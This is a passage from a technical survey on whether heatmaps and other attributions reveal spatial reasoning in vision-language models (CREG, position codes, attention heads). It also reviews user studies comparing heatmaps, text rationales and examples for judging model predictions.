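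Another option is to change the question instead of the photograph. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) turns "Is A to the left or right of B?" into "Is B to the left or right of A?", which reverses the correct answer. This catches a model that always answers "left", but it can still miss a shortcut like H's. If A is in the left half of the image and B is in the right half, a model can answer both questions correctly by checking only where the first-named object is, so the test should include pairs where both objects are in the same half.

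Researchers can also make the exchange inside the model. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) applies an intervention called mirror swapping to the model's internal vectors at chosen words and measures how much the model's prediction about position changes. On COCO photographs, swapping at the objects' names had a much larger effect than swapping at the same number of other words. This method creates no seams because no pixels change, but the edited vectors may form a combination that the model never normally produces. The result shows where the model holds information about position, but not which image regions that information came from.

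A more local test shuffles the pixels within a region, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) applied this test to a model that maps floods in satellite radar images. Shuffling mostly preserved the evidence for the class in uniform areas of water or land, but it damaged the model's separation of water from background in mixed areas. The model therefore depended on the arrangement of pixels along boundaries. This result provides little evidence about relations between whole objects, and a shuffled boundary is also an unnatural image.

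Image generators could produce cleaner tests by drawing the same objects in different arrangements. *Stranger Things* (2026) studies generated scenes in which objects appear without their typical neighbours. To test the role of arrangement indirectly, it measures how consistently pairs of objects are arranged in COCO, such as a rider above a horse. The generated scenes do not follow these arrangements, so a model that relied on them should recognise objects less well when their pair has one dominant arrangement in COCO. The paper finds no measurable effect of arrangement beyond that of how often the two objects occur together. But consistency of arrangement and frequency of co-occurrence were correlated, and the sample was too small to separate them, so an effect of arrangement could still exist.

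The paper leaves the direct test to future work: drawing a pair in its usual arrangement and in one that violates it. Even with better images, a model might respond to the strangeness of the scene instead of to the relation, because a horse above its rider is a rare sight. A useful control would be an equally unusual scene that keeps the rider on the horse, such as one set in a kitchen.

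## Do heatmaps follow the direction when a model answers a question about left and right?

If a vision-language model correctly says that a ball is to the left of a car, we might expect the heatmap for that answer to be brighter on the car's left than on its right. Tan, Feng and Du (2026) tested this with the Compass Relational Evidence Graph (CREG), which converts any heatmap into a set of compass directions using only the heatmap and boxes around the two objects.

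### A compass centred on the reference object

Each question asks where a target object, such as the ball, is relative to a reference object, such as the car. CREG describes every cell of the heatmap by its direction $\theta$ and distance $\rho$ from the centre of the reference object, $(x_A, y_A)$:

$$\theta = \operatorname{atan2}\big(-(y - y_A),\ x - x_A\big), \qquad \rho = \sqrt{(x - x_A)^2 + (y - y_A)^2}$$

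The function atan2 turns a horizontal and a vertical offset into an angle. Right is 0°, up is 90° and left is 180°. The vertical offset needs a minus sign because image rows are numbered from top to bottom.

CREG then divides the circle into eight sectors, each 45° wide, and adds up the heat in each one. If $r$ is the heat of a cell and $S_k$ the set of cells in sector $k$, the sector's share is

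$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{S_k} r\, e^{-\rho^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{\text{all cells}} r\, e^{-\rho^2/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad \sigma = 1.2\, d_{AB}$$

where $d_{AB}$ is the distance between the centres of the two objects. The exponential reduces the influence of distant cells. A cell at the target's centre counts 0.71 times as much as one at the reference object's centre, and a cell twice as far away counts 0.25 times as much.

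The direction error compares the centre of the hottest sector with the true direction from the reference object to the target:

$$\text{error} = \big|\big((\theta_{\text{peak}} - \theta_{\text{true}} + 180°) \bmod 360°\big) - 180°\big|$$

Suppose the ball is directly left of the car, at 180°, and the hottest sector is the upper left, at 135°. Then $(135 - 180 + 180) \bmod 360 = 135$, and subtracting 180 gives −45, so the error is 45°. The largest possible error is 180°. Tan and colleagues count a map as broadly correct if its error is at most 45°, so this map just passes. A random map should have an error of about 90° on average and pass a quarter of the time.

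### Heatmaps compared with a plain box

The main experiments used Qwen2-VL-7B, and further tests used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each question offered four numbered options (left, right, above and below), and the model had to answer with a number. The questions came from three sets of photographs: 240 from the benchmark VSR, 300 from COCO (COCO-Pairs) and 296 from Visual Genome (VG-Spatial). VSR has no object boxes, so Tan and colleagues kept only a fifth of its positive test examples, those in which they could match both objects to COCO's boxes.

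They also ran CREG on maps that did not come from a model. One spread heat evenly over the target's box and left the rest of the image dark. The table gives the average direction error in degrees for Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Heatmap | VSR | COCO-Pairs | VG-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even heat in the target's box | 32.7 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| Gradient-weighted attention (Chefer) | 61.1 | 49.4 | 49.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 63.1 | 53.5 | 54.8 |
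| RISE | 62.0 | 56.9 | 47.1 |
| Contrastive gradient × activation | 71.0 | 66.3 | 52.9 |
| Attention rollout | 74.8 | 76.1 | 72.0 |
| Integrated Gradients (60 questions per set) | 75.3 | 79.1 | 90.7 |
| Random | 89.9 | 94.2 | 91.4 |

The best heatmaps have some directional structure, but their errors are 28.4° to 34.4° larger than those of the box. On COCO-Pairs, the best method was broadly correct for 62.0% of questions, compared with 97.3% for the box. Grad-CAM was the best method for the other three models on this set, with errors between 53.5° and 58.1°.

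The box has an unfair advantage because it contains the answer's location. Tan and colleagues say that it is not a neutral baseline and involves no reasoning. The box still does poorly on VSR, perhaps because many objects there overlap. If a large target box extends past the reference object's centre, some of its heat falls on the wrong side.

The test conditions may account for some of the heatmaps' error. Qwen2-VL-7B answered only 55.4% of the VSR questions and 41.9% of the VG-Spatial questions correctly, so the averages include many cases where it may not have identified the relation. RISE used 150 random masks per question, compared with the 8,000 Fel and colleagues used for each masking map, so its maps were probably noisy.

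### Using a relation without heat in its direction

A model can use a relation even if most of the heat is on the wrong side of the reference object. To decide that a ball is left of a car, it has to find the car too. Suppose a faithful map puts 60% of its heat on the car's headlights, just right of the car's centre, and 40% on the ball. After the distance weighting, the headlights have a weight of about 0.59 and the ball 0.28. The hottest sector is therefore on the right, and the error is 180°, the maximum.

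Tan and colleagues used artificial maps to check whether CREG favours heat on the target alone. Over 500 random layouts, a single peak on the target had an error of 11.5°, equal peaks on both objects 12.3°, and five peaks along the line between them 12.5°. Rounding to 45° sectors alone produces an average error of about 11°, so all these maps were nearly perfect. Heat on the reference object therefore does no harm if it is spread evenly around the object's centre. On real objects, heat is often uneven because it tends to fall on distinctive parts such as headlights or a face.

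A low error is not evidence that the relation mattered, either. If the target is a green square and the reference is a blue square to its right, a map with equal heat on both squares would have almost no direction error. But that map is the correct occlusion map for both F, which requires green to be left of blue, and G, which requires only that both are present. CREG measures where the heat is relative to the reference object, so it can't distinguish F from G when their heatmaps are the same.

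### Changing the label, the centre and the layout

Three further tests examined whether the compass depends on the relation in the question. In the first, Tan and colleagues kept the image fixed and drew heatmaps for each of the four possible answers. The compass matched the chosen answer 24.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Compasses for opposite answers were almost identical, with a divergence of 0.004, where 0 means identical distributions.

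A faithful map could produce this result, even though it looks like strong evidence against the maps. If the ball is on the left, it is evidence both for "left" and against "right". A map that highlights the ball for all four answers matches the direction of exactly one, so it scores 25%. Tan and colleagues also warn that the gradients for the answer tokens may be correlated, which would weaken the test.

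They also reversed the roles in the question, asking where the car is relative to the ball. The peak moved by 98.5° on average (standard deviation 52.7°). Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the maps respond to the question to some extent. However, two compass directions chosen at random would differ by 90° on average (standard deviation 55°). So the maps may have changed with the wording, but this result gives little reason to think they changed in the right way.

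The second test compared different centres for the compass. If the heat were organised around the reference object, the error should be smallest with the compass centred on that object. On COCO-Pairs, the error was 58.1° from the reference object, 54.0° from random points and 49.0° from background points. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a map concentrated on the target would also show no advantage for the reference object, because the compass would point at the target from anywhere in the image. Background points may do better because both objects often lie in roughly the same direction from them, so heat on the reference object adds less error.

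In the third test, the target stayed in place and the reference object moved. Changes in direction accounted for 1.3% of the variation in the compass and changes in location for 6.9%, while most of the variation came from differences between images. This is the most direct evidence that the maps contain little directional information, though the effect of location is also small.

CREG can detect a strong directional pattern. Tan and colleagues mixed heat on the target with an artificial wedge of heat at right angles to it. When the wedge made up 30% of the mixture, the compass followed the wedge in 63% of cases. But we have no reason to expect such a wedge in a faithful map of a model that compares two positions.

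### Better answers without better directions

Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 201 COCO-Pairs examples using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They tried three extra training goals: placing heat in the correct direction, placing heat on the target, and separating the four relations in the model's internal vectors.

| Extra training goal | VSR accuracy | VSR error | VG-Spatial accuracy | VG-Spatial error |
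|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 55.4% | 61.1° | 41.9% | 46.0° |
| Heat in the right direction | 73.8% | 61.7° | 56.1% | 51.8° |
| Heat on the target | 75.4% | 70.0° | 57.4% | 62.5° |
| Separate relations | 70.8% | 65.2° | 61.1% | 48.8° |

Training raised accuracy every time but never reduced the direction error. Training the model to put heat on the target gave the largest errors. One possible reason the error didn't fall is that the training goals used simpler heatmaps than the evaluation, so the model could satisfy a goal without improving the heatmaps that were evaluated. Small differences in the table mean little, because the untrained model's error on VG-Spatial was 49.2° in another run. The gains in accuracy may also come partly from learning to answer with a number, which wouldn't require any change in the evidence.

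Newer models show a less consistent pattern. Accuracy on VSR rose from 55.4% for Qwen2-VL-7B to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 71.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but the directional error of each model's best heatmap also rose, from 61.1° to 66.8° and 69.5°. The best heatmaps came from Chefer's method for the oldest model and from Grad-CAM for the other two, so this comparison mixes methods. When Grad-CAM is used for all three models, the error still rises on VSR, but on VG-Spatial it falls slightly with each generation, from 54.8° to 53.0° and 51.3°. Tan and colleagues claim only that accuracy and direction don't reliably improve together, and the results support that.

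The CREG paper also stresses that CREG evaluates what current attribution methods reveal, and that a heatmap that follows the direction only weakly doesn't mean the model lacks an internal representation of space. Other experiments have looked for such a representation directly.

### An order code in the same model

Qwen2-VL-7B is also the main model in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, where it correctly answered nearly every question about rows and columns of three coloured squares. In one experiment, the researchers ran the model on two images with different colours and questions. The answer was the left square, which was red, for the first image and the right square, which was black, for the second. They then copied the internal vector at the last word of the second question into the first run, one layer at a time.

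Copying the vector had no effect up to layer 19, and the model still answered "red". When the vector was copied at layer 23 or later, the model answered "black", so the vector already contained the colour. At layers 20 to 22, the model answered "blue", the colour of the right square in the first image, so the vector must have contained the position of the answer without its colour. No heatmap in the CREG experiments could have shown this, because the vector belongs to a word and has no location in the image.

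Most of the order information comes from the image encoder. The experimenters trained simple classifiers to predict an object's position in the row from the object's tokens, and these classifiers also worked on background tokens in the same vertical strip. This is another reason not to expect heat in one direction. A faithful map might highlight a whole strip to the left of the reference object, spreading its heat over the sectors at 135°, 180° and 225°. When the experimenters removed the encoder's order information, accuracy fell sharply but stayed above chance, because the language model rebuilt some of the order in its middle layers.

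They then strengthened the order code in COCO photographs by adding the classifiers' directions to every image token. This corrected 40.2% of Gemma-3-4b's wrong answers and 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, while adding random directions corrected 9.6% and 13.1%. They chose the strength separately for each question, which inflates all four figures, but the gains persisted when they chose it using other data.

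### Position codes on the names of objects

*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* isolates the position code that a model attaches to the word for an object. The experimenters placed objects in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid and recorded the vector $\phi$ at the object's name in the question. For cell $(i, j)$, they calculated

$$\Delta(i, j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[\phi_n(i, j) - \bar{\phi}_n\big]$$

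where $\bar{\phi}_n$ is the average vector for object $n$ over all the cells. Subtracting it removes what the object is and leaves where it is. If the vector for "cup" is (5, 1) with the cup on the left and (5, 3) with the cup on the right, the average is (5, 2) and the position codes are (0, −1) and (0, 1).

Replacing an object's code with its mirror image should then reverse the model's answer. Across eleven models, this edit reversed a median of about 64% of answers about COCO photographs, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same size. The photographs did not change, so the answers depended on the code.

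When LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 answered wrongly, their codes tended to put the two objects in the wrong order, which suggests that the mistake happened before the language model reasoned about the positions. A heatmap that highlighted both objects would look the same whether the model had their order right or wrong. In LLaVA-1.5, codes for height also changed the answers to questions about depth, so the model apparently confused "above" and "below" with "in front" and "behind". These results come from simple questions and models of up to 14 billion parameters, and larger models may work differently.

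*Beyond Semantics* proposes one reason why position information in a model can have too little effect. The vectors of image tokens can be so large that they outweigh the position signal when the model calculates attention. Scaling these vectors down improved spatial reasoning.

### Attention during spatial questions

Attention maps may be more informative about spatial questions than CREG's results for rollout suggest. *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaVA-1.5 with questions about pictures of two objects on clean backgrounds. It measured how much each layer's attention overlapped with boxes around the objects, and whether the overlap predicted a correct answer. The AUC was 0.948 in layer 17 and 0.520, close to chance, in layer 1.

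This result is compatible with the near-zero correlations that Mann and colleagues found, because they measured how sharply the attention was focused, not what it was focused on. But the overlap might not cause the correct answers. For example, the same correlation would appear if the model often failed on "under" and objects under a table received less attention because they were partly hidden.

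Interventions provide better evidence. Image tokens made up about 90% of LLaVA's input but received only about 10% of the attention, so Chen and colleagues first increased the attention to all of them equally, which didn't help. They then redistributed attention within the image by multiplying the scores that determine the weights. For example, scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Doubling the scores sharpens the weights to 0.98 and 0.02, and halving them smooths the weights to 0.73 and 0.27. Their method, AdaptVis, sharpens the attention when the model is confident and smooths it when it is not, and it raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points on spatial benchmarks. Where the model attends therefore affects its spatial answers, but answering correctly requires more than finding the objects.

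Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention in Space*, looked for attention heads that specialise in spatial tasks. They broke 1,142 questions into 3,759 smaller ones and labelled each with the abilities it required, such as recognising objects or perceiving positions. They then trained a classifier to predict these labels from the heads' outputs and used it to identify the most informative heads for each ability. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 1% of heads were noticeably important for spatial perception.

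Accuracy on the spatial subquestions was 53.4% when Ma and colleagues suppressed the spatial heads and 75.9% when they suppressed the same number of random heads. However, several of their scores for random suppression are identical, to two decimal places, to scores the paper reports elsewhere for the unaltered models, so it is unclear how informative this control is.

Suppressing the spatial heads reduced the model's accuracy on 200 VSR questions from 62.5% to 21.8%. VSR questions are true-or-false, so a model that had lost only its spatial ability should still get about half right by guessing. The much lower score suggests that the model often stopped giving usable answers. Strengthening the spatial heads raised accuracy by only 1.3 points, or two or three questions. The heads clearly affect the model's accuracy, but these experiments don't establish that their function is specifically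 spatial.

### Comparing two objects

Some relations, such as whether two objects are the same, have no direction. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers without a language model to decide whether two small objects had the same shape and colour. In a harder task, the networks saw two pairs and had to decide whether both pairs were "same" or both were "different". Transformers first trained with CLIP or DINOv2 reached at least 97% accuracy on both tasks.

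In the CLIP model, attention in the early layers stayed mostly within each object. Around the middle of the network, it moved to the other object in the pair, and in the harder task it then moved to the other pair. One would expect this order from a network that compares objects pair by pair. A transformer trained from scratch on the simpler task did not develop these stages.

Lepori and colleagues edited the network's internal vectors to find out what it was comparing, because attention patterns alone could not show this. They found separate directions for shape and colour in the early layers. When two objects in an image differed only in colour, they could change the network's answer from "different" to "same" by replacing one object's colour information with information that matched the other object's colour, taken from the network's run on another image. A heatmap would presumably highlight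 both objects before and after this edit.

They also gave both objects the same colour vector, one the network had never encountered. A network that had learned the general relation "same" should still answer "same". The network usually did so when the new vector was the sum of two familiar ones, did so less reliably when the vector was a blend of two, and failed when the vector was random. So it had learned a relation that extends beyond the colours in its training images, but only to vectors that resemble familiar ones.

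## Which format helps people judge a model?

People may like an explanation that doesn't help them predict the model's output or notice its mistakes. Researchers therefore measure these separately, by asking people which format they prefer, having them predict the model's output for new images, or having them decide whether a given output is correct.

### Doctors with heatmaps, text or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heatmaps with written rationales in a study of 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant looked at 80 X-rays. An AI system suggested one finding for each X-ray, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. Participants saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap added, 20 with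 a written rationale added and 20 with both. The suggestion was right 70% of the time in every condition.

Participants thought they were using four different AI systems, but the same image classifier made all the suggestions. Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps. A language component, trained on sentences from radiology reports, wrote the rationales from the image features and the predicted finding.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They agreed with the AI in 67.3% of cases when they saw only text, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other explanations. Agreeing more often helps when the AI is right, and 70% of its suggestions were right, so a gain of about 3 points on those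 would cancel a loss of 7.3 points on the rest. Two formats can therefore give the same overall accuracy even though people accept more of the AI's mistakes with one of them.

The quality of the explanation also mattered. Three radiologists rated each explanation's clinical correctness, and Kayser and colleagues split the explanations into a better and a worse half. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its highly rated explanations misled participants into agreeing. In another, it wrongly suggested a collapsed area of lung, and its poor explanations helped participants notice the error.

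The combination of text and heatmap did best when a right suggestion came with a better explanation or a wrong suggestion came with a worse one. In these cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher with both formats than with no explanation. Estimated accuracy was 76.5% with text alone, which implies about 77% with no explanation, 79% with a heatmap and 84% with both. The gain from the combination remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, though some of the study's other effects did not.

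A doctor at work could not count on that gain, because they would need the radiologists' ratings to tell which cases match. In the other cases, explanations tended to do harm. For example, when a wrong suggestion came with a better-rated rationale, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than with no explanation. Kayser and colleagues selected the X-rays to spread the ratings as evenly as possible, so good and bad explanations may occur in different proportions in a hospital.

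"Correct" here means clinically correct, not faithful to the classifier. Suppose a classifier recognises pneumonia from a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays. A faithful heatmap would highlight the label, and radiologists would rate it as poor. A doctor who saw the heatmap might reject a correct suggestion. This experiment would count that against the heatmap, even though the heatmap had exposed a serious fault in the classifier.

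The experiment also did not vary spatial or relational content. The rationales could mention the location and size of the evidence, but no group read versions without this information. We therefore can't tell whether location information or something else caused the differences between formats. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people may trust language too much because it sounds assertive or human.

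One result suggests that showing location helped. When participants correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated less clinically correct heatmaps as more useful. Ratings of text, or of text combined with heatmaps, did not show this pattern. A doctor who knows where pneumonia would appear can see at once that a heatmap highlights the wrong place, but a wrong sentence may still read like a normal report.

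### What people prefer

The doctors and students preferred text, although it made them more likely to accept wrong advice. The table shows how they ranked the conditions afterwards and how long they took per X-ray.

| Condition | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 42.8 |
| Both | 2.05 | 40.0% | 43.1 |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14.4% | 36.0 |
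| Heatmap | 3.11 | 6.7% | 39.6 |

Text had the best average rank, though slightly more people ranked text with heatmaps first. On average, participants estimated that the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. Adding a heatmap to the text took almost no extra time.

Finzel and colleagues also compared formats, using CoReX, their method for learning rules about the relations between parts. Four people with experience in identifying or photographing birds ranked explanations for a network that sorted similar species into two groups. One task used sparrows and the other used blackbirds. The participants ranked a heatmap, a verbal version of the learned rule, a combination of the two, and an official description of the species by how useful each was for distinguishing the birds. The combination and the official descriptions generally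 ranked above the heatmap or the verbal rule alone.

The experts agreed fairly well about the sparrows (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70) but not about the blackbirds (0.18). An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. There were only four raters, so the results may also depend heavily on who took part.

The official descriptions ranked high even though they contain no information about the network, so the experts were probably judging how well each option described the birds. Finzel and colleagues conclude that combined explanations help people assess the quality of a network's classifications, but nobody in this experiment had to predict the network's output or find its mistakes. The combination also contained everything in the heatmap and the verbal rule, so its higher rank doesn't show that the relations were the useful part.

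### Predicting what a classifier will do

Experiments from 2020 and 2021 tested whether heatmaps help people predict a classifier's output. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants first saw 12 similar images with the network's results. Half also saw LRP heatmaps for these 12 images, but nobody saw a heatmap for the photograph itself.

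Participants with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time and those without them 55.1%, a barely significant difference. Both groups did worse than someone who always answered yes, who would have scored 71.4% because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs.

Participants expected the network to be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in only 42.9%. Across all groups, they correctly predicted the outcome in 79.4% of cases where the network recognised an animal that was present, 46.9% where it reported an animal that was absent, and 36.7% where it missed an animal. Heatmaps helped little with missed animals, because the map for an undetected animal usually highlights very little.

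Heatmaps changed what people paid attention to. In a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, participants listed features that they thought the network used. Features that a heatmap could highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 83.9% of the answers from people who saw heatmaps and 54.6% of the answers from those who did not. The other answers were general properties such as background, colour and image quality. Heatmaps' effect on attention is helpful if the network relies on ears and legs. If it fails on dark photographs, heatmaps may direct people away from the cause, because darkness is not confined to one part of the image.

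Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger experiment with 1,150 people and three tasks. Participants studied images together with a classifier's outputs and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the classifier's outputs for new images shown without heatmaps. To test whether highlighting alone would help as much as real explanations, one group studied heatmaps of the visually striking parts of each image, which were unrelated to the classifier.

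In the first task, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, the classifier sorted leaves that non-experts find hard to identify. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had labelled wrongly. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last of three sessions. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image.

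| Heatmap during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Colin and colleagues measure usefulness by dividing accuracy with heatmaps by accuracy without them. For Grad-CAM in this session, the ratio is 84.1/62.9 = 1.34 for huskies and wolves, but 54.1/58.8 = 0.92 for ImageNet. Over all three sessions, none of the heatmaps they tested improved predictions on ImageNet.

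These differences make sense given what people needed to learn. To understand the husky classifier, they only had to notice that the heat was on the background and not on the animal, which even a coarse map could show. In ImageNet photographs, the heat may fall on the object whether or not the classifier labels it correctly, and the user has to work out which property of the object caused the mistake. Colin and colleagues found that measures of how complex a heatmap was, or how hard it was to tell what it highlighted, were better predictors of when heatmaps failed to help people than tests of faithfulness were.

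Alqaraawi and colleagues' results fit the same explanation, since a heatmap that highlights a cat's ears doesn't show how the network will respond to a cat in a different pose. But neither experiment included written rationales, so they can't show whether text or heatmaps better help people predict what a model will do.

### Catching a classifier's mistakes

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested whether people could tell when a classifier was wrong. In the main experiment, 320 people saw images with the classifier's label and confidence, and judged whether each label was correct. Some also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images with that label. One type of heatmap came from a program that highlights the main object in any photograph, without access to the classifier. Extremal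 Perturbation, another method in the table, searches for the small part of an image that maximises the classifier's confidence. The test images included ordinary photographs and others altered slightly to fool the classifier.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday categories (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
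| Main object, no access to the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

For everyday categories, people were significantly better at judging the model with similar images than with Grad-CAM, and the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. For dog breeds, people were significantly worse at judging the model with similar images or Extremal Perturbation than with its confidence alone. Most people can tell a bird from a boat when they see examples of each, but when they don't know the breeds, three photographs of similar dogs may make a wrong label look convincing.

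Nguyen and colleagues also calculated accuracy for unaltered photographs, weighted by how often easy and difficult ones occur. For ImageNet, a rule that accepted any label above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence but no explanation reached 84.8%, and heatmaps raised this to as much as 88.8%. The heatmap that ignored the classifier was among those that helped, so part of the gain may come from drawing attention to the object rather than from explaining the classifier's decision. For dog breeds, people did worse than the confidence rule with or without heatmaps.

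*HIVE* (2021) tested explanations from Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree in experiments with nearly 1,000 people. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are classifiers that explain a decision by comparing parts of the image with stored examples. The explanations made people trust predictions, even wrong ones, and were too similar for people to tell which predictions were right.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to how *HIVE* tested the classifiers that use stored examples. The experiment hid how strongly each example matched, and it grouped the examples by class, although many such classifiers don't work that way. The paper also argues that people's detailed ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. The objections about stored examples don't apply to the Grad-CAM results, which agree with those of Nguyen and colleagues.

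### Does the colour of a heatmap matter?

Poor results could be due to how heatmaps look rather than what they contain. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) present an account called CUE, which divides understanding an explanation into perceiving it, comprehending it and interpreting what it shows about the model. They tested heatmaps with 455 people in three colour schemes: blue-white-red, Coolwarm, and Cividis, which was designed for people with impaired colour vision. Each participant saw 16 images with heatmaps and judged whether the AI's prediction was correct.

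Participants' average accuracy was 51.4%, close to chance, but their average confidence was 73%. The other reported scores suggest that they accepted about 70% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. The study had no group without heatmaps, so we don't know whether the heatmaps helped.

The 78 participants with visual impairments, most of them colour-blind, were about as accurate as the others but reported less confidence and more effort. Both gaps were larger with the Cividis colour map than with the blue-white-red one, contrary to what Labarta and colleagues expected.

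This is weak evidence against Cividis. The published tests compare people with and without impairments within each colour scheme and do not compare the schemes directly. The reported group sizes also look wrong. They are the same for every scheme, but the larger confidence gap for Cividis has a weaker p-value than the smaller gap for blue-white-red, which couldn't happen if the groups were the same size. A better colour scheme also has little chance to improve accuracy when people are nearly guessing.

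### Checking a rationale when the image is hidden

Some users of vision-language models, including blind people, can't see the image and have to rely on text. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether quality scores help people decide when to believe such a model. Participants saw a question, the model's answer and its rationale, but not the image.

The first score, Visual Fidelity, measures whether the rationale is true of the image. A language model turns the rationale's claims into yes-or-no questions, and a second model that can see the image answers them. The score is the share of yes answers. The other score, Contrastiveness, measures whether the rationale supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives:

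$$S_{\text{contrast}} = \frac{P(\text{rationale supports the chosen answer})}{\sum_{a} P(\text{rationale supports answer } a)}$$

The sum covers all possible answers. In one example, the model wrongly answered that a photograph showed noon, and its rationale mentioned a clock without giving the time. The rationale supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98, "afternoon" with 0.72 and "morning" with 0.01, so its Contrastiveness was 0.98/1.71, or 0.57. Half of the rationale's visual claims passed the check. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, a sign that the rationale is unreliable.

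On A-OKVQA, a dataset whose questions about photographs require general knowledge, showing this product raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with showing the rationale alone. The share of cases in which they believed a wrong answer fell by 15.4 points. Each condition had 300 judgements from 30 people, and "unsure" answers were excluded from the analysis. Random scores did not produce the same improvement, so the benefit came from the information in the scores, not from the presence of a number.

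The scores don't measure faithfulness, however, because neither one tests what led the model to its answer. They also add new information, because the checking model, GPT-4o by default, receives the image, which the participant hasn't seen. In a further test, He and colleagues renamed the scores, for example to a general "AI confidence", but kept the numbers the same, and this made little difference. Participants apparently used the scores as a measure of confidence, without considering what they meant.

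Listing the visual claims that had passed the check helped people somewhat more than showing the Visual Fidelity number, but describing the alternative answers helped less than showing the Contrastiveness number. A list of checked claims could include "the ball is left of the car", but the check's reliability depends on the model that performs it. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o often fails when directions depend on a viewpoint other than the camera's.

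### Which format leads, and what about relations?

The doctors and medical students preferred text, while the bird experts preferred text combined with heatmaps. Heatmaps, with or without text, helped people catch the AI's wrong advice better than text alone did. For everyday objects, similar training images helped people catch mistakes better than heatmaps did. Heatmaps sometimes helped people predict a classifier's outputs better than no explanation did, but these experiments don't compare heatmaps with text.

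None of these experiments had a task whose answer depended on how parts were arranged. Finzel and colleagues included relations in their explanations but collected only rankings. Shitole and colleagues came closer. To compare their graphs of image patches with two kinds of heatmap, they had participants predict a classifier's confidence when only a new set of patches was visible. Success depends on knowing how combinations of patches affect that confidence, but the patches always stayed in their original places.

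A suitable experiment could use model F, which requires a green square to be left of a blue one, and model G, which requires only that both are present. Participants would study explanations of images with green on the left, then predict the output with the squares swapped. Ideal occlusion maps would not help because they are the same for both models. A sentence saying that green had to be on the left would lead participants to predict correctly for F but incorrectly for G. The experiment should therefore also include unfaithful sentences to measure how often people believe them.
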